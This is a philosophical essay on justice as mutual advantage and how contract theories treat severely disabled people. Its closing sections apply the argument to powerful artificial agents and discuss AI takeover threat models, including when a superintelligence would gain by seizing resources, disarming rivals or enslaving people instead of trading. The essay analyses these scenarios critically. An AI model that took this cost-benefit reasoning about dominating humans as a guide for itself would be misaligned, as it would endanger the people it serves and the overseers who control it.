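On Eriksson's account, Vanderschraaf's theory requires only that contributors do better than they would with no rule. Vanderschraaf might say that *everyone* must do better, in which case the exclusive rule would fail because it gives two of the ten workers nothing. But he would then be assuming that those two belong to the group whose advantage counts, which is the point in dispute.

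Sugden has a different explanation of how they come to be included. Workers who have long followed the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute may easily come to understand it as a rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute *if he can*. Hume noticed that people tend to extend general rules beyond the cases they arose from. Or the workers may find it inhumane to deny such important insurance to people who, through no fault of their own, can't pay for it.

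Once people have adopted the inclusive rule, each keeps following it out of self-interest, and they come to feel that they ought to. Sugden thinks this feeling arises partly from resentment. A sick man who has good reason to expect help resents a workmate who deliberately withholds it, and onlookers sympathise with the sick man.

The resentment of weak people can therefore have some effect, although Hume's powerless creatures could never make us feel theirs. But it does so only if other people sympathise. The despised orphan could expect little sympathy from the villagers, and a baby is too young to expect help or resent its absence.

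Sugden concludes that the contributors owe help to the other two as a duty of humanity rather than justice. He doesn't see why it would matter whether it is a duty of justice as well. Eriksson thinks it matters a lot. In her 2024 article, she imagines five people who grow tomatoes together. An outsider who took no part can ask them for some tomatoes, but he can't complain of injustice if they refuse. People who can't work are in a much weaker position if they have to appeal to others' generosity than if they can claim a share as a matter of justice. Eriksson adds that the growers' right to refuse seems clearest if the outsider chose not to help. It seems less clear if he wanted to help but couldn't, and especially doubtful if he has no other way to survive.

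Because Sugden thinks duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice, his view may protect the two disabled workers better than Vanderschraaf's in one respect. If the eight contributors agreed to drop them, Sugden could say that the eight had violated a duty of humanity, whereas if justice is only mutual advantage, they have just moved from one acceptable convention to another. But Sugden's protection relies on sympathy, as Hume's did.

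### Whether protection is possible, certain or likely

Some of this disagreement arises because critics make different complaints. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three: that a theory of mutual advantage cannot protect vulnerable people, that it may protect them but can't guarantee that it will, and that it probably won't protect them.

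Vanderschraaf's game answers the complaint that protection is impossible, since a single example is enough. Contractarians can say more about people who are helpless only some of the time. Van Schoelandt points out that hardly any society thinks a person loses her claims to justice when she falls asleep. Mutual advantage easily explains this, because everyone has to sleep.

He accepts that contractarians can't guarantee protection, and thinks they have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. They could say that no theory can make people behave well, since villagers who accept the justification test may still let a disabled man starve. But those villagers would be violating the test. If justice is only a matter of mutual advantage and the local convention excludes the man, his neighbours can let him starve without acting unjustly. This seems a much worse fault in a theory of justice,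 because the man can't use the theory to object.

A critic may also believe that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone, vulnerable or not, wherever questions of justice arise. Vanderschraaf's game can't satisfy her, because it shows that people with certain payoffs and a certain system of punishment can have selfish reasons to share, while she thinks they should share even when they have none.

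How likely people who can't contribute are to be protected depends on the circumstances. In the ten-worker example, excluding one such person saves each contributor 0.1 a period. With only one colleague who can't contribute, the contributors may not bother to change the rule, but with five, each of them could save 0.5. Eriksson adds that contributors may be able to leave. Tomato growers who don't want to share can start another garden, but most citizens can't easily start another state. They can still stay and change the rules so that what people receive depends on what they contribute. Van Schoelandt thinks philosophers should study which conditions make inclusion more likely, make people vulnerable, or help them to cooperate.

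These answers concern whether vulnerable people receive the benefits of justice, and Van Schoelandt deliberately leaves aside whether anyone owes them those benefits. The two disabled workers might get their 2.4 only because the contributors owe it to one another to keep the rule.

Vanderschraaf worries that his theory may include too many creatures. Without the Contribution Requirement, a society might require its members to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. Replacing the two disabled workers with two horses would change none of the numbers, as long as the horses fell sick as often and the contributors treated them as always in good standing. In *Strategic Justice*, he argues that communities will probably limit membership to humans because this boundary is easy to recognise. That would help disabled people, but a community could instead limit membership to people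 who can work, since this boundary is often easy to recognise too.

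## Making the contract fair before anyone bargains

Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, rejecting the bargain view's starting point as well as its results. As Stark explains, he thought that people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. A division that reflects how well each party can threaten the other still settles them that way. In his view, bargaining theories lacked a status quo "that is acceptable from a moral point of view". His remedy was to have people agree on principles before they know how much power they have.

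### Choosing without knowing one's strength

Rawls imagines the parties making this agreement in what he calls the original position. Each party represents someone who will live under the principles, and tries to get that person as many rights, opportunities and goods as possible. The parties take no interest in one another and feel no envy. But they choose behind a veil of ignorance, so no party knows the talents, social position, values or temperament of the person he represents.

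Of the two farmers, A can grow 6 sacks alone and B can grow 2. Together they can harvest 12 sacks, or 15 if A takes on extra work, which he will do only if he gets at least 8. If A does the extra work and they split the surplus equally, he gets 9.5 sacks and B gets 5.5. If A can first seize B's grain at no loss to himself, he gets 11.5 and she gets 3.5.

A party who doesn't know which farmer he represents has no reason to reward A for being able to seize grain. He can start from an equal split of 12 sacks, 6 for each farmer. If A instead gets 8 for the extra work, B gets 7, so both do better than they would under equality. Giving A any more would reduce B's share. Rawls thinks the parties would choose 8 and 7 because they want the worst position to be as good as possible. His difference principle therefore allows inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as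 possible.

The veil stops the parties from bargaining over the principles, but A can still bargain once the principles are in force, since he gets his eighth sack by refusing to do the extra work for less. According to Lister, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people who truly accepted the difference principle would not demand unusually high pay for ordinary work. If A accepted it, perhaps he should do the extra work for 7.5 sacks and leave B with 7.5 too.

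### Two uses of "reciprocity" in *Political Liberalism*

Stark notes that Rawls used "mutual advantage" and "reciprocity" interchangeably in *A Theory of Justice* but separated them in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In the later book, he reserves "reciprocity" for his own view, which measures gains relative to equality rather than to people's present or expected situation. If B gets 5.5 sacks, she gains compared with the 2 she could grow alone but loses compared with the 6 she would get from an equal split of 12.

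Rawls also proposes a criterion of reciprocity, which concerns the reasons citizens give one another. Citizens who propose terms of cooperation must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not just because they are weak, dominated or manipulated. Suppose the strong man offers the forced harvester bread for a lifetime of service. The harvester might be wise to accept if he would otherwise starve. But the offer fails the criterion, because only the harvester's weakness makes it worth accepting.

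The criterion is a version of the justification test and closely related to Scanlon's formula. It applies whether or not the harvester could ever hurt or help the strong man. Rawls also uses "reciprocity" in a second sense, which is about benefits. This isn't the bargain view either, since it measures gains against a baseline of equality. But reciprocity in this second sense covers only people who take part in cooperation and do their share, which Rawls assumes all citizens can do.

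### The people Rawls postpones

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls adopted Hume's condition that people must be roughly equal in their powers. Stark points out that bargainers need this condition but Rawls's parties don't, since they agree without knowing how strong anyone is. Rawls doesn't mention the condition in *Political Liberalism*. Instead, he assumes that all citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life" and sets aside disabilities so severe that they prevent this.

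The phrase "over a complete life" includes children who will work and old people who have worked. *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (Stark 2007) also reads the assumption as excluding only people who couldn't take part even if society were committed to accommodating them, so a man who uses a wheelchair isn't excluded merely because the town hall has no ramp.

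Suppose A and B have a neighbour, C, who will never be able to work. A party who might represent C will reject 8 sacks for A, 7 for B and none for C. He will also reject 8 for A and 3.5 each for B and C, because an equal split of the ordinary harvest gives everyone 4. But if he knows that everyone he might represent can work, he will choose 8 and 7 as before. He even has a reason to oppose giving C anything, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the people he might represent would have to contribute and could never benefit.

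Rawls took it as obvious that "we have a duty towards all human beings however severely handicapped", which includes C. As Stark notes, Rawls didn't say whether this is a duty of justice. He called C's case a problem of extension, to take up after settling the terms of cooperation between people who can cooperate, and admitted that he might not find a solution.

Brian Barry thought it bizarre that Rawls treated disability as a complication, because Rawls held that nobody deserves their natural talents and that these should not determine people's shares. A severe disability is a very clear case of undeserved bad luck. Stark answers that something can be undeserved and still be relevant to what a person should receive. Because C cannot work, his relation to the harvest differs from A's or B's. This seems right, but it may be a reason to give C more, and it is hard to see why it should justify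 leaving him out when the parties choose the principles.

Stark thinks the postponement is a mistake. She contrasts it with his discussion of abortion, where he starts with adult women, and conclusions about that simple case can guide us in harder ones. But in a contract theory, the principles are legitimate because the people subject to them would choose them. C will have to live under the institutions that A and B's representatives design, and we can't infer what C's representative would choose from what theirs would.

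### What Kittay and Nussbaum reject

Eva Kittay, in *Love's Labor* (1999), rejects the assumption of full cooperation and the idea that we can deal with dependency later. Everyone needs care in infancy and most people need it again before they die, so she thinks a theory meant to include everyone must account for dependency from the beginning.

Her criticism also concerns the people who provide care. Suppose C's sister, D, who is as able as B, gives up farming to feed and wash him. If the parties imagine a society in which nobody needs care, nobody in it has to provide care either, so they have no reason to ask what D should get for her work or how much of it others may expect of her. Kittay keeps Rawls's egalitarianism. Stark describes her as modifying and supplementing his principles so that a single set covers everybody.

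Martha Nussbaum rejects more of the theory in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). *Respecting Human Dignity* (2009) reports that she objects to the idea of justice as mutual advantage, to the assumption that all citizens cooperate fully, and to the picture of the citizen as "free, equal and independent". She also criticises Rawls for basing justice on two "moral powers", the capacities to have a sense of justice and to form a conception of a good life. Lister reports her point that people who can't grasp abstract principles may still be capable of "complex forms of reciprocity". For example, C might return his sister's affection and learn to take turns without being able to say what fairness is.

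Her objection to mutual advantage seems stronger against Gauthier than against Rawls. Samuel Freeman replies that Rawls always meant benefit relative to a fair baseline, and that only the imaginary parties are self-interested. Citizens who use the original position to think about justice need not be. But this reply doesn't help C, since a fair baseline for the people who can work still leaves him out.

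Henry Richardson tried to answer Nussbaum's criticism by redesigning the original position without assuming that everyone can cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum conceded that this largely avoids excluding people who cannot, but suggested that without reciprocity and rough equality of powers the theory is no longer really a contract theory. She is right if a contract must be an exchange of benefits, but Richardson's version still qualifies if a contract can be an agreement on terms that everyone has reason to accept. In that case, though, its authority comes from the justification test.

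### Including dependents at the second stage

Stark tries to include C without changing what A and B owe each other. In Rawls's imaginary agreement, the parties first choose principles, then a constitution and then laws, learning more about their society at each stage. Stark would keep the assumption of full cooperation at the first stage and drop it at the second. Delegates choosing a constitution would have to suppose they might be unable to work, so they would guarantee a minimum covering food, shelter, transport and other basic needs. Some delegates would turn out to be trustees for people without the moral powers.

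Stark keeps the assumption at the first stage because she thinks the difference principle would otherwise not account for what people contribute or need. If A, B and C get 4 sacks each, B gets no more for a year's work than C gets without working. And if C needs 6 sacks because he is ill, he still gets 4. Stark thinks contribution and need are both legitimate reasons for claiming a share, but different ones.

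It is less clear how much C would get. Stark wants the minimum to be as high as the difference principle allows, where that principle protects the worst-off person who can work. Here that is B, who can get at most 7 sacks. If C got even 1 sack, B would get at most 6, so on a strict reading the limit leaves C with nothing. Stark could say the community must set aside C's minimum first and apply the difference principle to the rest. That would fit her view that the minimum is a constitutional requirement, but the difference principle would then no longer limit the minimum.

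Beaudry has a different complaint, that Stark makes room for a principle of need without justifying it, so that it looks *ad hoc*. He suspects that the principle really rests on benevolence or care. The minimum is *ad hoc* as an extension of mutual advantage, since A and B gain nothing from it. But Stark does justify it, on the grounds that rules are legitimate only if they are justifiable to the people who must live under them. C's claim therefore comes from this test of justification rather than from anything he can offer.

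In her 2009 article, Stark recommends treating Rawls's principles as only part of a theory of justice. They would govern relations among people who do not depend on others, and reciprocity would be a condition only in those relations. Everyone who counts as a person would still have a claim to justice, and other principles, not yet worked out, would determine what dependents should receive. She thinks people who cooperate may take advantage of one another, while dependents are more at risk of neglect and loss of standing. If we followed Kittay and looked for one set of principles, we might find none that was justifiable to both groups.

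D makes this separation difficult. The principles that determine how much care C should have also determine how long D has to work, so neither set of principles can be settled before the other. Stark accepts that we might have to make drastic changes once we had both parts.

Stark does say something useful about D, drawing on Gauthier's remark that sociability becomes a source of exploitation when it leads people to accept arrangements that would otherwise leave them worse off. D loves her brother and would never abandon him, so she can't credibly threaten to stop working. Other people could therefore leave all the work to her and give her nothing in return. Stark's anti-exploitation principle forbids people who could do something in return from exploiting D's affection. So even among people who can cooperate, she makes shares depend on contribution rather than on the power to withhold it.

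### Refusing to reciprocate and being unable to

Stark limits reciprocity to some relationships. Lister keeps it as a condition of distributive justice in general, but counts only a refusal to reciprocate against people, not an inability to. This leaves the question of why reciprocity should matter at all if it isn't a way of getting benefits.

Lister (2011) answers in *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* that sharing fairly is meant to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals, which nobody can do alone. If A shares his grain with B while she refuses to share hers, he reduces the inequality between them, but they still don't have such a relationship. He therefore has to share only if he has reasonable assurance that B would do the same. Some duties, such as the duty not to torture, don't depend on assurance because they protect something besides the relationship.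 C's inability to work doesn't threaten the relationship, so Lister concludes that distributive justice still covers disabled people.

On this account, the duty comes from A's and B's equality, and reciprocity only limits it. Lister's later book has the same thesis and treats reciprocity as a limiting condition on other duties, according to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity" (Oxford UP, 2024)*.

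Lister's view also gives the villagers a reason to do more for C than hand him a share of the grain. If C can't leave his hut without help, he is at the mercy of whoever is willing to carry him. Lister thinks justice requires the services and changes to buildings that would let disabled people deal with others as equals and avoid such dependence. It doesn't require a society to spend everything it has on ever smaller improvements in one person's life, because it aims to prevent domination rather than cancel out every difference in luck.

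But some people could never recognise anyone as an equal. Lister accepts that we owe them duties of humanity but not of justice, unless they had the capacity in the past or will develop it. He doesn't regard this as a flaw, because he thinks widening justice too far would weaken its demands. Rawls was more cautious. He said that having the moral powers is sufficient for having claims to justice, and that even if it were also necessary, it would be unwise to withhold justice from anyone for lacking them.

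Lister replaces mutual benefit with the narrow form of the justification test, which covers only people who can take part in mutual recognition. If C's disability is severe enough, he is again in the position of Hume's creatures, to whom we owe kindness but not justice. He is excluded because of his limited understanding rather than his weakness, but the result for him is the same.

### Trust instead of bargaining

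In *Justice through trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) blame the exclusion of disabled people on the picture of the social contract as a hostile bargain, and want to replace it with a culture of trust. Beaudry thinks this is the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities. As Beaudry reads them, they argue that cooperation depends on confidence that others will be fair. B can learn a lot about A by watching how A treats C, who can neither reward nor punish A. C therefore contributes something valuable, partly because others could so easily exploit C.

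Beaudry objects that trust can mean different things. In one sense, he trusts that somebody will take a purse he leaves on a busy metro platform. Business partners may only need to predict each other's behaviour in this way, but C needs his carers to have his interests at heart. A town of merchants could have plenty of the first kind of trust, backed by courts and written contracts, and still neglect C.

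C's contribution is also easy to replace. If B could learn more about A from a public register of unpaid debts than from his treatment of C, she would no longer need C as evidence. Silvers and Francis might reply that a good society needs people who care about one another as well as people who pay their debts. That is surely true, but the reply assumes we should care about C, which a bargainer has no reason to grant. Their argument therefore still derives C's protection from mutual benefit if trust is only prediction, and assumes moral concern for him if trust is more than that.

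Another of their proposals has less to do with benefit. They argue that many people with severe cognitive impairments can work out an authentic conception of a good life with the help of a collaborator, such as a relative who knows them well. If so, more people have one of Rawls's moral powers than philosophers tend to assume.

### Giving up Hume's conditions

Wolf (2023), in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, thinks Stark's two stages give C's claims too little weight, because the parties choose the basic principles before anyone represents him. Wolf is responding mainly to Asha Bhandary, whose *Freedom to Care* (2020) tries to improve Hume's account. Bhandary adds to the circumstances of justice the fact that everyone needs care in childhood and most people need it in old age. People who cooperate therefore share an interest in providing care, but Wolf objects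 that they could still leave out anyone who has always been dependent, as the farmers who insured one another could.

He would therefore stop using Hume's conditions to decide whom the parties represent. The parties would represent everyone who has claims in their own right, including people who will never have the moral powers. They could do this even if such a person's life is hard to imagine, because anyone who provides care has to interpret the needs of the person receiving it, and courts already appoint guardians for people who can't speak for themselves.

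The main worry about this proposal is cost. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that the difference principle could impoverish everyone else to pay for medical procedures that barely keep a few people alive. Stark avoids this problem by applying the principle only to people who can cooperate. Wolf answers that parties who might represent taxpayers and carers as well as patients would reject any principle that demanded so much. He admits that they might also have to qualify the difference principle, and notes that Rawls later allowed for a prior principle of basic needs.

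Such a change could be bad for B. Lister observes that Nussbaum, too, allows that including disability might mean replacing the difference principle with an "ample social minimum". Once everyone had enough, A could take most of what was left, whereas the difference principle would have made him justify every sack beyond an equal share. But we could protect both B and C by meeting C's needs first and applying the difference principle to what remained, as long as enough remained for A and B to live on.

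Of these repairs, Wolf's relies most openly on the justification test. He keeps self-interest inside the original position, but moral considerations determine whom the parties represent and what they know. He is somewhat vague about which characteristic gives someone claims of their own, and says only that they must have interests a guardian could represent. If the capacity to be harmed is enough for that, the parties may have to represent C's dog as well.

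### Care alongside the contract

Beaudry suspects that all such repairs have the order wrong. Philosophers start convinced that C belongs to the community, and then look for a talent, a potential or a contribution that would qualify him. If they found none, most of them wouldn't change their minds, so something else must explain why he belongs.

Beaudry would keep contractual thinking for the relationships it suits and add fiduciary and caring ideals to it. A fiduciary must act for another person's benefit, as a guardian does for a ward. If D manages money for her brother C, it would be absurd for her to ask what he offers in return before deciding not to steal it. It would also be odd to say that C deserves her care because he is nearly a contractor. Beaudry adds that treating severely disabled people as active participants can obscure how much of their lives involves receiving care.

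He admits that this pluralism needs much defence. He would have to show that roles and relationships give people duties, and that the community's relationship with people like C is mainly of this kind. He would also need a principled way to settle conflicts, such as when C needs someone at night and D needs to sleep.

Another difficulty is that some people have no guardian like D. If nobody has become C's guardian, we still have to explain why the village must provide one. A bargainer would say it need not. The justification test gives a better answer if it covers everyone who can be harmed, because the villagers could hardly justify letting C starve beside a full barn by pointing out that he was nobody's brother. Care may best explain what a good guardian does each day, while the test explains why other people can't simply leave C without one.

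### A fair starting point or a neutral one

A contractarian can complain that these repairs give up on the original problem, which for Gauthier was to derive morality from premises that a selfish man would accept. If Rawls makes the parties ignorant of their strength because strength is irrelevant to justice, he has already decided something important about justice. A may admit that he would have agreed to 8 sacks if he hadn't known who he was, but he does know, and he can get 11.5.

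Rawls would accept much of this. He used the original position to work out what follows from treating people as free and equal. We can still learn something from it, since it isn't obvious in advance that free and equal people would allow A to have more than B. But it gives A no reason to comply if he doesn't care whether he treats B as an equal.

The best reply to the contractarian is that his own starting point gives him less than he wants too. Suppose A and B settle on 11.5 and 3.5 because A could otherwise seize her grain. B has a reason to keep the terms only while A can still seize it. She will have every reason to demand more if her sons grow up and can defend the barn, so A has every reason to keep them weak. Rawls calls a settlement that depends on the balance of power a *modus vivendi*, a truce much like a treaty between hostile states.

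Truces can be very valuable, and people who keep one long enough may come to trust each other. But while B is weak, she can say only that she would prefer better terms, not that the current ones wrong her. And A doesn't need a truce with C.

Gauthier wanted more than a truce, so his Lockean proviso excludes whatever A could gain by seizing B's grain. This adjusts the starting point before anyone bargains, so he can't object to Rawls simply for doing the same. He can say that he adjusts it less, since he lets A profit from his greater skill, while Rawls allows this only where it also helps B. Wolf adjusts it further, giving C a claim even though he has no skill to sell. Each adjustment protects someone the previous one left exposed, but gives A less reason to accept the result for his own sake. If A must gain from every term he accepts, C gets nothing unless somebody with leverage asks for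 it on his behalf. To give C a claim of his own, we have to count his hunger before we ask what he can do for A.

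## The agent who needs no one's cooperation

On the bargain view, A owes C nothing because C can neither help nor harm him. If A became so powerful that he no longer needed the others' work or feared their anger, he would lose his duties to everyone else in the valley too, even if they were healthy, skilled and hard-working.

To owe nobody anything, A has to be both safe and self-sufficient. Strength might protect him from his neighbours, but he could still want their help with the harvest. Even if he could feed himself, he might still be afraid of them.

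### The shepherd's ring

In *The Republic*, Plato describes a man who is safe but not self-sufficient. Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opens the ground, Gyges climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He discovers that turning the ring inwards makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

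Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He says both would take what they liked from the market and kill or free whomever they pleased, each "like a God among men". If someone had the ring and never used it to do wrong, people would privately think him an idiot, but they would praise him in public for fear of suffering injustice themselves. Glaucon doesn't believe this himself, and Socrates spends much of the rest of Plato's dialogue trying to show that the just person is happier than the unjust one.

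The ring protects Gyges from punishment, but he still depends on other people. He needs the queen's help to kill the king, and his new kingdom would be worth little without subjects to farm, fight and pay taxes. In Gauthier's terms, the ring makes him opaque, so people keep cooperating with a cheat they cannot detect. A defender of the bargain view can still call him unjust, because he breaks rules that he relies on others to keep, but will have difficulty explaining to him why he should care.

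Glaucon's other example, the man strong enough to resist any agreement, doesn't need a ring. He never makes an agreement, so he has none to break, and on the bargain view he isn't unjust.

### Irresistible power

Hobbes denied that any human being is in this position. He wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. Much of his theory depends on this. As long as everyone keeps a natural right to everything, nobody, however strong or wise, can expect to live out his natural life. Everyone therefore has a reason to give up that right if others will do the same.

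A being whom nobody could kill would not have this reason. Hobbes accepted this consequence in the case of God. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that God's right to rule people, and to afflict them as he pleases, comes from his "irresistible power" and not from his having created them or being good to them.

1. By nature, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
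2. People lose this right only by giving it up.
3. They give it up because they can't enforce it and are safer without it.
4. Someone with irresistible power can enforce it and is already safe.
5. So he has no reason to give it up, and he keeps it.

This argument applies to anyone with such power, not only to God. Hobbes says that if any man had possessed it, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone "according to his own discretion". Since Hobbes thinks that people act unjustly only by taking back a right they have given up, someone who has never given up any right cannot act unjustly.

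Hobbes illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, a good man who suffers terribly and demands to know why. Job's friends assume that he must have sinned. On Hobbes's reading, God agrees that Job is innocent and justifies the suffering by his own power, asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Many believers would instead take the question as a reminder that Job knows too little to judge God's reasons, which implies that God has reasons that would justify the suffering if Job could understand them. Hobbes's argument doesn't require such reasons, so it would justify an omnipotent demon equally well.

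The right Hobbes derives is also a weak one. He defines a right as a liberty, so an irresistible ruler has a right to command B only in the sense that he has no obligation not to. His power alone gives B no duty to obey him, or to stay if she sees a chance to escape. She may obey out of fear or hope for a favour, both of which Hobbes mentions among the reasons weak people honour powerful ones. But he also says that nobody can give up the right to resist someone trying to kill them.

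### Big and Little

The bargain doesn't bind an agent who does better by harming someone than by cooperating with him, even if the agent isn't omnipotent.

Suppose two men, Big and Little, live alone on an island. Each can give himself one happy day or give the other man two. Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. Big is an egoist, so he cares only about his own happiness.

Each man gets one happy day if both look after themselves, and two if they work for each other. Big would therefore have a reason to become a constrained maximizer if he couldn't burn Little. But burning Little gives Big three happy days, so Gauthier's theory gives Big no reason to spare Little. Little's pain doesn't change this, even if it is a thousand times greater than Big's pleasure.

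Gauthier's proviso doesn't protect Little, because it is only a condition of cooperation, and Big prefers the fire to any fair cooperation Little could offer. Big might have promised not to burn anyone if he hadn't known which of the two men he would be, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are.

Little can make a more desperate offer. He can work for Big and ask only for his life in return, while Big spends his own time making himself happy. Big would then get three days, the same number he would get from the fire. This isn't a fair agreement by Gauthier's standards, but Little has every reason to propose it.

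How much the fire has to be worth to Big depends on how much Little can do for him.

| Happy days Little can give Big | What Big gets from a fair exchange | What Big gets from Little's unpaid service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0 | No exchange, so Big makes 1 for himself | 1 |

If Little can give Big only 1.1 days, a fire worth 1.2 days is better for Big than a fair exchange, and a fire worth 2.2 days is better for him than owning a slave. If Little can give him nothing, any fire worth more than one day is Big's best option. Little still has some protection, because Big has to give up a happy day of his own to light the fire. If Big could have both the day and the fire, he would burn Little for the slightest amusement.

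Gauthier might say that few people are like Big, and that people who cooperate on good terms usually come to care about one another. This is probably true, and it helps explain why ordinary people seldom treat their partners as Big treats Little. But Big never begins to cooperate with Little, so he has no chance to come to care about him.

### Rivals and hidden powers

A defender of the bargain view might follow Hobbes and say that no real agent is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Little may have friends, and a group of weak people can overpower a strong man while he sleeps.

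This gives strong people reason to be careful, but not always to be fair. A strong man may do better by disarming his neighbours and forbidding them to meet than by treating them fairly, just as A did better by taking B's land and hiring a guard than by cooperating with her.

Hobbes says that the most reasonable way for a frightened man to protect himself is "anticipation", mastering everyone he can, by force or trickery, until nobody can endanger him. Fear of a coalition can therefore make a strong agent more oppressive. If he masters everyone, he no longer has to worry about coalitions.

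An agent with no visible rivals might still worry about someone stronger whom it hasn't met. Suppose Big thinks that a hidden power may be watching and would take away 100 happy days if he burned Little. Burning Little gives him only one day more than a fair exchange would, so he should spare Little if he thinks the chance of this punishment is greater than one in a hundred.

But this fear restrains Big only if he believes that the hidden power would punish cruelty in particular. It might care nothing for Little, or it might despise mercy. Another speaker in Plato's dialogue complains that people commonly say the gods send misery to many good people and happiness to the wicked. If Big thinks he is just as likely to be punished for mercy, and just as severely, the two fears cancel out. The longer he goes without finding any sign of a hidden power, the less either fear will restrain him.

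### Artificial agents

Some writers on artificial intelligence think humans may one day build agents that are to us as Big is to Little. Big's burning of Little isn't due to stupidity, and great intelligence wouldn't necessarily make such an agent a good neighbour. Intelligence helps an agent recognise both when cooperation would serve its ends and when it would not. Philosophers who want to show that morality is rational for everyone may therefore be too quick to predict that capable agents will cooperate.

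The circumstances that make humans cooperate may not apply to these systems. A person alone in the wilderness can do little more than survive, and to use other people's skills he has to persuade, pay or frighten them. Countries depend less on cooperation. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns cut itself off from most foreign trade for more than two centuries. A country that conquers another can also take its land, mines and factories directly.

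Artificial agents might be more like countries in these respects. As long as a system needs people to maintain its data centres, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. If its own robots could do the work, it would lose this reason. And a system that had prevented rivals from arising would have no other agents of similar power to cooperate with or fear.

A single system may be unlikely to gain this much power, since several laboratories are competing to build such systems. One model can also run as a huge number of copies with different instructions, and these copies might have trouble cooperating. But many powerful systems could be just as bad for people if they cooperated among themselves and excluded people, as the five strong households excluded their labourers.

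Another hope, based on the economic principle of comparative advantage, is that powerful systems would trade with us even if they were better than us at everything. Suppose a system can make 100 tools or grow 100 sacks of grain in a day, and a person can make 1 tool or grow 4 sacks. The system gives up 1 tool for each sack it grows, but the person gives up only a quarter of a tool. If they trade at half a tool per sack, the person can sell 4 sacks for 2 tools instead of making 1, and the system gives up 2 tools for the grain instead of the 4 it would give up by growing it.

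This shows that both do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the system does better by trading than by taking the person's land. If it could use few resources to grow 50 sacks on the field where he grows 4, it would gain more by driving him off. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but many farmers no longer found the horses' work worth the cost of hay.

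*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humans' position under an artificial agent with bees' position under humans. People have a reason to look after bees because bees provide benefits that are hard to replace, and an artificial agent might have a similar reason to look after people. The essay adds that the possibility of future benefits might be enough to make it spare us. This is a sensible point about an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need, but such an agent might keep only a few people in case they became useful, just as a seed bank preserves a plant without preserving the forest where it grew.

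A powerful system might also care about people a little. A comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* attributes this suggestion to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Even slight concern could benefit people greatly. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that a sufficiently advanced system could keep people happy or well using a negligible share of its resources, and points out that even selfish humans set aside large areas of land for conservation.

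A system that cared a little about people might spare them even if they were neither useful nor dangerous, so this reply seems more promising than the others. But humans protect wild birds and also keep billions of chickens in miserable conditions, so a little concern may give way as soon as there is something to gain. The system might also care about the wrong thing. If it wanted only to keep people contented, it might drug them. Even if the reply works, accepting it means giving up the bargain view, because the system would spare people out of concern for them, not because of anything they could offer or threaten.

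### A superintelligence that taxes instead of stealing

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) tries to show that even a system that does not care about people would often hold back. He imagines an artificial superintelligence that wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and can either buy it from people or take it.

If people can punish theft, and punishing it would harm them less than the theft would, the system will trade. If the system is too strong for them to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient system will take only part of the zinc so that they stay.

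Now suppose that people cannot leave either. If the system takes everything, they will have less reason to produce zinc in future, so it may do better by taxing them. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T* what it gets each year from taxation. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. It will choose taxation if

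*T* ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* ÷ (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *s* is 2 and *T* is 6. By taxing, the system gets 4 less this year but 4 more in every later year. It will tax people as long as next year's income is worth at least half as much to it as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because, unlike a human ruler, it has no natural lifespan.

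Finally, Thompson considers a system that has only one chance to take anything. He draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce only what they need to live on, there is very little to steal, and the system may have to pay in advance for anything more. For example, if the zinc will be worth 8 to it on delivery and it could get 6 by ignoring people and doing something else, it will pay as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than a quarter.

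Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't impose credible punishments, they can't leave, and the system is impatient.

But his argument for taxation also assumes that the system needs people to produce the zinc. Suppose it could seize the mines and run them with robots, so that *s* rose from 2 to 7. The left side of the inequality would then be 3δ, which can never reach 4, so the system would do better by taking everything, however patient it was. Greater patience would make theft more attractive, because the mines would bring in 7 a year and taxes only 6.

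Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the system could mine zinc better than people can, it might leave the mining to them and use its computing power for harder problems. But people also use land and energy the system might want. And *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* predicts that robots would be much cheaper and more reliable than people for physical work, and that a superintelligence would not need to force people to do intellectual work. If so, withholding our labour would give us little leverage.

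A system strong enough to take people's zinc could presumably also take back any payment it had made in advance. People might get around this by asking for something they could use immediately, such as food or medical treatment. But if the system could force or trick them into working, it would not have to pay them at all.

Thompson admits that the system might enslave people. He argues that a patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time, and that its self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. But a self-interested owner would still have reason to be cruel when cruelty was profitable. Many plantation owners had a long-term interest in their slaves' work and whipped them to get more of it.

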